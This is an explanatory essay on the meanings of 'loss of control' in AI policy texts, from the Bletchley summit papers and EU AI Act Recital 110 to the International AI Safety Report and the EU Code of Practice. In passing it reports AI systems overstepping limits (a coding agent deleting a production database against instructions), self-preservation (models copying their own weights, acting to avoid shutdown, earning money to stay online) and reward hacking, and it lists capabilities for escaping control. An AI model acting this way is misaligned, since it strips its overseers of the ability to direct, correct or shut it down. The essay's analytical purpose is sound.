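# What "Loss of Control" Means in AI Policy Texts

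## What can "loss of control" over AI mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, "loss of control" refers to events in which people can no longer direct AI, contain it or keep hold of it. The term appears in a California statute, in the European Union's code of practice for makers of large AI models, in international scientific assessments, and in the safety policies of companies such as Meta and xAI. Writers use it for different events. Some mean that an AI system acts against the people running it. Others mean that a developer's model has leaked, that a government cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading, or that a society has handed so many decisions to machines that it no longer controls its own direction.

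Keeping these meanings apart requires some technical terms. A *model* is a program produced by training, and its behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. An AI *system* is a model together with the software, tools and permissions around it. *Oversight* is the means people use to watch what a system does and step in, from activity logs to an off switch.

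*Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This would not ordinarily count as a loss of control. Control can also fail without misalignment, because a system with the intended aims can malfunction.

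### What the grammar leaves out

The phrase "loss of control" turns two verbs into nouns, although somebody loses and somebody controls. Linguists call this nominalization. In *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, Billig reviews what the linguist Roger Fowler and others found about its effects. "Police attack protestors" names the attackers, while the headline "Attack on protestors" does not. Any English speaker can turn the sentence into the headline, but no rule of grammar can recover the sentence from the headline, because the headline contains less information. Fowler's list of what disappears includes who did what to whom, and when.

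People who write this way may not be hiding anything. Billig points out that the scholars who warn against such nouns often use them in their own prose. Still, readers of "loss of control" have to supply the missing information themselves. They can recover most of it by asking four questions.

**Who had control?** Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to somebody, so one group may be in control while another has lost it in the same situation. Definitions differ on whose control matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a far more demanding condition, that a system operate outside *anyone's* control. A model in the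 hands of a criminal gang is outside its developer's control, but the gang may control it.

"Loss of control" usually refers to control over the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt it. Chin and colleagues think people care more about other things, such as a reliable supply of food, and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. They might also keep control of what matters to them while having little direct control over AI systems. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the literature moves from losing control of an AI to losing influence over the world without explaining how one leads to the other.

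A common way to classify how control is lost is to distinguish *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from *passive* loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that oversight stops working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* devotes its chapter on the subject to the active kind and covers the passive kind in a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy. Control can also be lost through theft or deliberate release, neither of which fits easily into these two categories.

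**Can people regain control?** In ordinary English, a driver who skids for a second and recovers has lost control of the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of emergencies on which of the two applies. That seems sensible for emergency planners, who can do far more when recovery is extremely costly than when it is impossible.

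### Four senses

Different answers to these questions give the phrase four senses. The official definitions mostly concern the first sense and differ on its details. The examples below are invented.

| Sense | Who had control, and over what | How they lose it | Can they regain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | Those who build or run an AI system, over what it does | The system acts against their instructions or oversight | Often, by shutting it down, unless it can prevent that | A retailer tells its purchasing agent to stop ordering stock. The agent opens a second account and carries on. |
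| **Custody** | A developer, over where its model runs and who uses it | Somebody steals or leaks the weights, or the developer releases them and later regrets it | Hardly ever, once others hold copies | A contractor leaves a laboratory with the weights on a drive and rents out the model to strangers. |
| **Proliferation** | A state, over who has dangerous AI capabilities or knowledge | Others download, copy or independently develop the capability | Rarely, since people do not unlearn a method | A government forbids the export of a model that finds flaws in power-grid software. Within a year, firms in five other countries have built their own. |
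| **Societal** | Humanity, over its economy, culture and government | People hand over decisions bit by bit to systems that work as intended | In principle, but at a cost that grows with dependence | A country leaves budgets, then benefits, then hiring to AI systems. Twenty years later no official knows how to do the work or change the outcome. |

The custody and proliferation senses are easy to confuse because a theft of weights can involve both. They differ in who loses control, which is the developer in the custody sense and the government in the proliferation sense. In the power-grid example, the government's policy has failed even though no developer has lost track of anything. A developer may likewise want an open-weight release that its government fears.

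Older industries also use "loss of control" in more than one sense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched other safety-critical fields for a definition that would carry over to AI. In the nuclear industry, the phrase can refer to a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, which resembles the system sense. It can also refer to missing radioactive material, which resembles the custody sense. In aviation it can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. In pharmaceuticals it has described the uncontrollable spread of latent infections. Stix and colleagues concluded that the other fields were little help because their uses of the phrase varied so much.

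A stolen model that obeys its thief shows that the senses are separate. Suppose a gang copies a company's weights, strips out the safeguards and uses the model for fraud. The model follows every instruction. The company has lost control in the custody sense, but control has not been lost in the system sense, because the people now running the model can direct it and switch it off. Better alignment would not have solved this problem and might even have made the model more useful to the gang. Better security at the data centre would have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public instance of weight theft as of December 2025, but it also said that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

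The reverse also happens. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Nobody had taken the model, so anyone who counts this as a loss of control must mean it in the system sense.

A single event can also satisfy both senses. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server against its developer's instructions, the developer has lost control over both what the model does and where it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which experimenters presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model, given the opportunity, copied them to new servers. Anyone who mainly pictures this scenario will see little reason to distinguish the two senses, which may explain why so many texts do not distinguish them.

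Some cases are hard to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, some of which have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Suppose someone instructs an agent to stay online at all costs and later finds that they cannot stop it. The system sense probably applies because oversight has failed, even though the agent has followed its original instructions throughout.

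### Ambiguous, vague or general?

People who notice these varied uses tend to call the phrase ambiguous in the everyday sense, which covers three conditions that philosophers of language separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates them with simple words. "Bat" is *ambiguous* because it has separate meanings, one for an animal and one for a piece of sports equipment. "Bald" is *vague* because it has one meaning, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Aunt" is *general* because it has one meaning that covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without specifying which.

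Whether a phrase like "loss of control" is ambiguous, general or vague determines what two governments have agreed on when they sign a sentence containing it. If it is ambiguous, they may have agreed on nothing, because one may be promising to keep AI systems obedient and the other to protect model weights from theft. If it is general, they share a commitment, but one that specifies little. If it is vague, they agree about the clear cases but will disagree about doubtful ones. Diplomats don't reliably use these terms to mark the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the United States' "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan is a policy of being unspecific.

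Two tests for ambiguity give mixed results for "loss of control". The first checks whether a sentence that looks contradictory can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is simply a contradiction. If a model's weights were stolen, a security officer might say that the laboratory had lost control of the model, and an engineer might reply that it had not, since the model still did whatever its user told it. Both could be right, which suggests that the phrase has two meanings. The second test applies a single occurrence of a word to two things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" has to mean both "pale" and "not heavy". "The laboratory lost control of its model and the ministry of its budget" sounds normal, which suggests that the phrase has one meaning.

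A third test goes back to Aristotle, who advised looking for a single definition that covers every use of a term before concluding that the term is ambiguous. "Loss of control" easily fits one such definition, that somebody who could determine what happened to something no longer can. The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested checking whether other languages have separate words for the supposed meanings, a test that bears on the Chinese term *shikong*. This test needs care, because Croatian has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and nobody concludes that the English "uncle" is ambiguous. Kripke also thought it lazy to claim an ambiguity whenever a thesis runs into trouble.

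On balance, the ordinary English phrase "loss of control" seems general. It leaves open who or what loses control, what they lose control of, and how, so it can describe a wide range of cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* openly uses this breadth. Its single heading of loss-of-control risk covers AI systems that undermine control measures, people who passively cede control, deliberate releases, and a gradual growth of AI influence over the economy, culture and government.

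"Loss of control" becomes ambiguous when specialists assume a specific meaning and stop stating it. Researchers who study AI systems that resist shutdown use the phrase almost as a name for that resistance, while a security team may use it for a leak. Each group then reads the other's documents with its own meaning in mind.

Each of these narrower meanings also has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness observes that no amount of investigation can settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. The wiped database is a similar case, because someone could read every line of the logs and still be unsure whether to call it a loss of control or a bad software failure. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting such events, and one of them called the term "poorly defined to date", with a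 "very wide spectrum" of phenomena under it. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with examples ranging from a chatbot that gets round a safety rule to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. Proposals to redefine the term often start from the same idea, but a scale of severity only sorts cases within one meaning, so readers can't use it to tell whether a text is about disobedient systems or stolen weights.

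### Where the phrase appears

How much this matters depends on the kind of document. A summit declaration records a political position that governments have agreed on. No court enforces it, and a government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most. A standards document sets out definitions and procedures for engineers and auditors. Following it is optional until a law, regulator or contract requires it, but people who draft other texts tend to copy its definitions.

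A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, and only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as non-binding. The code's signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. The code has more force than "voluntary" suggests, because companies can follow it to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act. Companies that stay out must show compliance by other means.

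A statute creates duties that the state can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53, which is now law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, was only a bill, and a bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it.

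Someone eventually has to decide whether a particular event fits the wording of a statute. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had offered to trade a gun for drugs, and the law added a penalty for "using" a firearm in a drug crime. The Supreme Court held that the offer counted as use, and the penalty was thirty years in prison.

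## How did the phrase enter AI policy?

Researchers were writing about a "control problem" years before ministers warned of losing control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for the difficulty of ensuring that a machine far more intelligent than its makers would still do what they wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019). Chin and colleagues summarise Russell's problem as getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions and interests. Both books are mainly about control in the system sense.

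### An open letter about "our civilization"

The phrase reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The letter is directly linked to the earlier research. A footnote in it cites *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, and the institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

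The letter nevertheless uses the phrase in a different sense from the books. It appears in the last of a series of questions, after others about whether to let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, and "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us": "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" This is the societal sense, because people would lose control of civilisation. The institute did not say how the loss would happen. The question about jobs suggests a gradual handover, and the one about replacement suggests something closer to a takeover. The institute then wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, so it was also worried about which people are in charge.

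The institute mentioned control twice more in the letter. It described AI systems that not even their creators can "reliably control", which is the system sense, and laboratories in an "out-of-control race", which fits none of the four senses well because "out-of-control" describes competition between companies. The institute also wanted ways to track "model leaks", which are a custody concern, but it did not call a leak a loss of control.

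### The scope of the Bletchley summit

Six months later the phrase appeared in an official agenda. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, the UK government set out the scope of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It named two categories of risk. One was misuse, for example by someone who uses AI to help with a biological attack. The other was loss of control, which officials associated with advanced AI that people "would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

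That wording describes where the risks might come from but not what they are. Presumably the danger is that people try to align a system and fail. Officials gave examples of misuse but none of loss of control, and their glossary defines "narrow AI" and "mass automation" but not "loss of control".

The mention of alignment suggests the system sense, and the rest of the document supports that reading. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies. They worried that powerful models could become available to people "who might wish us harm", but they put misuse by such people under the other heading. Between March and September, then, the phrase had changed from meaning loss of control of civilisation to meaning loss of control of AI systems.

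### Two senses under one heading

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, brought back part of the older meaning. It came out on 25 October 2023, according to the government's *AISS Chair Statement*, and carries a notice that it does not represent government policy. Its reviewers included Bengio, who had also advised on the open letter, but they only commented on drafts, and there is no evidence that any of them chose the terms.

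The paper's chapter "Loss of control" names two factors that could contribute to it. People may hand over more and more important decisions to AI and find it increasingly hard to take them back. AI systems may also "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The UK paper therefore combined the societal and system senses more than two years before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separated passive from active loss of control.

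Ordinary incentives lead people to hand decisions over to AI. Organisations adopt it because it is cheaper than human judgement or at least as effective. Users overestimate its reliability, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. As production depends more on AI, restoring human control costs more, and removing the systems becomes risky because nobody fully understands what the systems have changed. The paper compares the result to climate change, which has proved difficult to stop even though many people can see it happening.

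This is close to the societal sense, although a subheading says people might hand over control to *misaligned* systems, and the societal sense doesn't require misalignment. But the examples are recommendation algorithms that increase consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. None of these systems resists its operators, who could switch them off but mostly choose not to.

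According to the paper, an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and had the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. These capabilities include manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, and copying itself and adapting without help. In October 2023 officials saw early signs of some of these capabilities but judged them insufficient to pose significant risks. One piece of evidence was an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model and afterwards agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. The study suggests that a model can shift people's views, but it is not evidence that any model was trying to gain influence.

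Officials put the two factors together because, they argued, an AI system seeking influence will gain it more easily if people have already handed over a great deal of control. That causal claim is sensible, but the two factors are still different events. A government worried about disobedient systems would fund research on alignment and containment, while one worried about dependence might require hospitals and ministries to keep staff who can do the work themselves. A reader can't tell from the heading alone which of these policies to support.

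In the paper, the summit's categories of loss of control and misuse also overlap. A system might be disposed to reduce human control because it has unintended goals, or because "a bad actor instructs" it to. A terrorist group that tells an AI to preserve itself no matter what is misusing it and, by the paper's account, also causing a loss of control.

The paper discusses leaks and open releases in an earlier chapter, on cross-cutting risk factors. Officials wrote there that a company can "maintain control over a model" by offering it only through its own interface, whereas an open release makes the model permanently available to copy and alter. This is control in the custody sense, and it appears outside the chapter on losing control. The paper also uses the exact words "loss of control" in its discussion of cyberattacks, where they refer to victims losing control over their personal data.

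At the summit, the phrase again referred to AI systems. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs’ summaries* (2023) lists a session titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Participants in a different session said that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, but they linked this problem to misuse.

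### Why not "misalignment" or "existential risk"?

The UK government had already used versions of both alternatives. In its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, it said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities that does not share human aims. In 2023, before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of leading AI companies. Downing Street's account of the meeting, reproduced in a forum post titled *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

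The week after the summit, MPs questioned Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two summit representatives, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), they asked what "safety" meant but not why officials had chosen "loss of control", and neither witness offered a reason. The explanation below is therefore an inference from what officials said about related matters.

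Officials may have wanted a calmer term than "existential risk". The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* reports that headlines after a television interview had already quoted Clifford as saying that AI could kill many humans within two years, and that he said they did not reflect his views. Some researchers also disliked the existential framing. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, one researcher whose work the discussion paper had cited complained that talk of an existential threat "diverts attention from the genuine issues". Mian told MPs that press reports had "massively oversold" the split between those worried about existential risks and those worried about present ones.

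Even if the phrase "loss of control" was meant to sound calm, ministers still described the risk in alarming terms. LBC's *‘Terminator-style’ loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says* (2023) quotes Sunak warning against being "alarmist" and then comparing the possible scale of the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called loss of control "more hypothetical" than other risks but was most concerned about it because its consequences would be the gravest. The headline suggests that the new phrase did not prevent questions about killer robots.

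It seems at least as likely that officials chose "loss of control" because they were sorting risks by cause, whereas "existential risk" describes how bad an outcome would be. An engineered pandemic might threaten human survival, but it would still belong under misuse. "Loss of control" gave officials a second heading alongside misuse, for dangers that need no malicious user, although their own paper did not keep the two separate.

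"Misalignment" does describe a cause, and officials continued to use the idea without the word. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a set of answers for the public, Clifford explained loss of control as advanced systems acting "in ways that are not aligned with our values and intentions", which is more or less a definition of misalignment in plain words. The simplest inference is that officials kept the researchers' concept but chose a label that needs no explanation. Regulators in other fields also knew the phrase already. Stix and colleagues found it in US road-safety documents, where it describes a car turning away from its driver's intended path, and in defence documents, where it describes an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon.

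"Misalignment" would also have been a poor fit for the UK discussion paper, which grouped risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper called discrimination by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem" but covered bias under societal harms. Its loss of control section covered misalignment, but also people gradually giving decisions over to AI. Researchers commonly divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which arise from the way many people and systems interact rather than from one bad actor or faulty machine. Gradual dependence on AI looks like a structural risk in that division.

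Clifford's evidence to MPs was equally broad. Asked to define safety, Clifford spoke of catastrophic risks from putting more and more social and economic processes under the control of AI systems. A few sentences later, Clifford raised the concern of whether a system does what its user intends. Clifford probably saw these as parts of one problem, although the first is the societal sense and the second is the system sense.

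American influence is harder to assess. Clifford told MPs that the US executive order on AI, which President Biden signed days before the summit, had a "very similar vocabulary" for "misuse and issues of control". British officials had been in weekly and then daily contact with the White House, so the two governments may have settled on the terms together. But the British scope document came out a month before the order, and the similar wording does not show which government influenced the other.

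### Recital 110 of the EU AI Act

The EU followed with its AI Act, which was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but do not themselves create duties. *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, describes the "systemic risks" of general-purpose AI models, the large-scale harms that the Act's strictest rules for such models address.

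According to the recital, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital doesn't name these approaches, but the wording is almost identical to the Bletchley Declaration's. It keeps the British pairing of misuse and control and the link to alignment, but not the phrase "loss of control". "Issues of control" is weaker, since an operator can have issues with a system without having lost control of it.

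In other ways the recital is narrower than the British texts. The scope document referred to "our values and intentions", while the recital mentions only intent and does not specify whose. This wording fits the custody sense badly, because a stolen model that does what its thief wants is still aligned with somebody's intent. The recital also does not mention people gradually handing over decisions. It lists harm to democratic processes as a separate risk, without mentioning control.

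The EU also divided the system sense differently. The British paper treated a model's ability to copy itself as one of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. The recital lists models that copy themselves or train other models separately from loss of control, and does the same with offensive cyber capabilities. It also lists the capacity of AI "to control physical systems", meaning control by the AI. A lawyer who searched the recital for "control" would therefore miss self-replication, which many researchers would count among the clearest warning signs.

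The word "unintended" narrows the category further by separating control problems from intentional misuse. But it fits badly with the British example of a person who deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control. Under the recital, that act is most naturally classed as misuse, even if nobody can then stop the system.

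## When has a developer lost control of a running AI system?

Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions "issues of control" without defining them, and companies that had to test their models for such issues needed something more definite. A year after the Act, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defined loss of control as the risks that come from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already defined it as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

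Both definitions mainly concern the system sense, and a wide range of experts and organisations helped negotiate each one. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups behind the Code. Even so, the same event can count as a loss of control under one definition but not the other.

### How the Report's definition changed

The Report's wording has changed with each edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described a future in which society can no longer "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents. The 2025 edition instead described AI systems operating outside "anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, kept "anyone's control" but replaced "no clear path" with the condition that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

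Under the new wording, a situation counts as loss of control even if people could recover, though only with great difficulty and at great expense. Stix and colleagues had pointed out three months earlier that the previous wording, "no clear path", left this open.

The 2026 definition replaced a condition about whether people know how to regain control with one about what regaining it would take. Suppose a government can stop a runaway system only by cutting the power to half a continent. Officials know what to do, so there is a clear path, and they have arguably not lost control under the 2025 wording, but they have under the 2026 wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which adopts the 2026 definition, plans for such emergencies. Its most drastic measures include shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

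The 2025 definition can also apply when the 2026 definition does not. Suppose engineers spend two days with no idea how to stop a system, until one of them finds that revoking a single password does it. They had no clear path to regaining control during those two days, which meets the 2025 definition, but regaining it took too little effort to meet the 2026 one. This makes the newer wording harder to use during an emergency, because people may not learn how difficult recovery is until they have recovered.

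The 2026 edition also separates loss of control from the everyday failures of existing systems, which it covers in a chapter on reliability. It describes three conditions for a loss of control: a system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, tend to use them that way, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 the Report described early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that judgement in July.

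### What the Code requires of developers

The Code's definition helps determine what a company must test for, while the Report's definition imposes no obligations. The Code defines the term in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may also indicate what governments elsewhere will come to expect.

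Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the chapter must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains the procedure. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses the risks a model poses and compares the result with that level. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps until the risk is acceptable. It sets out its general method in a document called a Framework and applies that method to each model in a Model Report.

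A company must decide, before anything has gone wrong, how much risk of losing control is acceptable. A broad definition of loss of control does less harm in a rule like this than it would in a criminal law. If the definition is too broad, the company runs some unnecessary tests, whereas a definition that is too narrow lets it ignore early signs that it is losing control.

The Code also gives possible causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full list, which includes misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, power-seeking and self-replication. Recital 110 had listed self-replication separately from problems of control, but the Code treats it as a possible cause of losing control. The Code's wording is that the risks "may emerge" from these causes, so it allows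 for others. However, every cause listed concerns what a model does or how it develops, and the list does not include theft.

### Where the two definitions differ

Under the Code, losing any one of the listed abilities is enough, because the definition joins them with "or". A developer that can still switch a model off but can no longer change its behaviour through further training has lost the ability to modify it, and so meets the definition. Under the Report's definition, a working off switch means somebody is still in control. The Code also does not mention recovery, so a developer that loses the ability to stop a model and regains it a few hours later has temporarily lost control under the Code, but probably not under the Report.

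These differences affect when a loss of control could happen. Stix and colleagues thought it implausible that any system already on the market would meet the Report's definition, but they did not think it implausible that one would meet the Code's. A company following the Code may therefore be looking for a loss of control that is already happening, while a ministry that has read only the Report prepares for a hypothetical one.

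The Code is less clear about whose control counts, because it refers only to "humans". If that means humanity in general, control is not lost as long as someone can still direct, modify and shut down the model, and the Code's definition is close to the Report's. If it means whichever humans are trying to use the model, the definition covers far more. A user who asks for help with a crime and is refused cannot direct the model, even though the developer trained it to refuse such requests. Calling this a loss of control would be odd, so "humans" presumably does not mean every individual user. It most naturally means the developer, since the duty falls on the developer, but the definition does not say so.

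Stix and colleagues quote a definition from a report on emergency preparedness by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. "Adequately" is about as vague as the Code's "reliably". But because RAND's definition includes the consequences, it excludes failures of oversight that could never have done much damage. Like the Code's definition, it does not require that recovery be difficult.

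The Singapore Consensus is closer to the Report. Its first edition, in 2025, referred to advanced systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition omits the reference to AGI but keeps "no clear path", five months after the Report dropped that phrase. This leaves two scientific definitions of loss of control in 2026. The difference is unlikely to be deliberate, since the Consensus describes itself as a complement to the Report and had Bengio on its steering committee.

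The Consensus also describes a situation that none of these definitions covers well. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to verify how well that oversight works. A developer in this position may be able to stop any of its models but have no reliable way to know which ones need stopping.

### The deleted database

In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. Stix and colleagues argue that this incident fits the Code's definition of loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the Report's, because regaining control was simple. For the same reason, they argue that the Code's definition also covers a system that cheats to get a high score on a test instead of doing the task.

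Stix and colleagues are clearly right about the Report. They used the 2025 edition, but the 2026 wording gives the same result. The Report's condition concerns the cost of regaining control over the system, which can be trivial even when the damage is enormous, as it is when a production database is lost. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction elsewhere, between stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway and standing the fallen pieces up again. Restoring the data is like standing the pieces up again.

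Whether the deletion fits the Code depends on what "reliably" means. One failure can be enough to show that something was unreliable. A car's brakes are not reliable if they fail on one hill, even if they work on every other. Following an instruction to leave a live database alone is similar, since people give that instruction because a single mistake would be serious.

But this reading is too broad. If a lawyer tells a chatbot to cite only real cases and it invents one, the lawyer could not reliably direct the model, yet few people would say that anyone had lost control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented precedents as a reliability problem and defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. If "reliably direct" in the Code refers to reliability in this sense, almost every error is a loss of control, and the Code's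 duty to assess this one risk becomes a duty to assess nearly everything a model gets wrong.

The word "losing" is also a problem, because people can lose only what they had. If coding agents in 2025 had never reliably followed such instructions, the user had less control than they thought, which is different from losing it.

The Code's definition also refers to a *model*, and Samwald and colleagues wrote the chapter for models, not AI systems. A coding agent is a system, and somebody had given this one permission to alter live data. With read-only access, the same model could have made the same mistake without causing harm.

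Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure, with a controller that acts on a process and sensors that report back. Control fails when the structure stops keeping the process within set limits. In the database case the limit was that nothing should change, so this was a loss of control in the engineers' sense. The model was not necessarily the cause. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard if the structure around it lacks the right checks. An engineer would therefore ask why no check stopped the agent from changing the data.

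The Code's legal setting narrows the definition further, because the Code treats loss of control as a *systemic* risk under the AI Act. According to a summary of the Act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, such risks are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact, either because the models reach so many people or because they affect areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. An incident involving one company's database hardly qualifies, but a widely used model that ignored the same kind of instruction in thousands of companies might.

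Stix and colleagues say only that loss of control is "arguably" already happening under the Code's definition, and their caution seems right. The deletion fits the definition's wording read in isolation, but in context it looks more like a warning sign that a developer should investigate when assessing the risk than an instance of the risk itself.

| Definition | What must fail | Must recovery be difficult? | Does the deletion fit? |
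|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's control over the system | Yes, with no clear path | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's control over the system | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
| The Code | Humans' ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | On the words alone, arguably; as a systemic risk, probably not |
| RAND | Adequate constraint by human oversight | No | Only if the consequences could have been catastrophic |
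| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Human control | Yes, with no clear path | No |

### What experiments have found

The Code requires companies to assess loss of control, but nobody had systematically checked how good the experimental evidence for it was. Risto Uuk and five colleagues tried to do this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that researchers think could help an AI system escape control:

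- agency, the ability to plan and act without help
- autonomous replication, the ability to make and maintain copies of itself
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- persuasion
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances
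- strategic deception

The Code prompted the study by Uuk and colleagues, but they started from four kinds of control distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, not from the Code's definition. Under *explicit* control, a system follows orders to the letter, which can be unsafe and is sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey me". Under *implicit* control, it interprets commands with common sense. Under *intention-based* control, it works out what people want. Under *delegated* control, it acts without orders, doing what it believes people would approve of. Uuk and colleagues count a failure of either of the middle two, implicit or intention-based control, as a loss of control.

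They used three kinds of validity to judge whether each study was good enough to support its conclusion, rather than simply counting positive results. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Content validity* is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property. *External validity* is whether the results would hold outside the experiment.

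One of the studies shows why all three kinds of validity matter. Researchers placed 16 models in scenarios where they faced being shut down, and the models sometimes acted to preserve themselves. But harmful action was the only option that would protect the model's goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving instead of self-preservation. The researchers tested only sudden crises and left out quieter strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. Nobody knows how often models would act the same way in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated the study "proceed with caution" on all three kinds.

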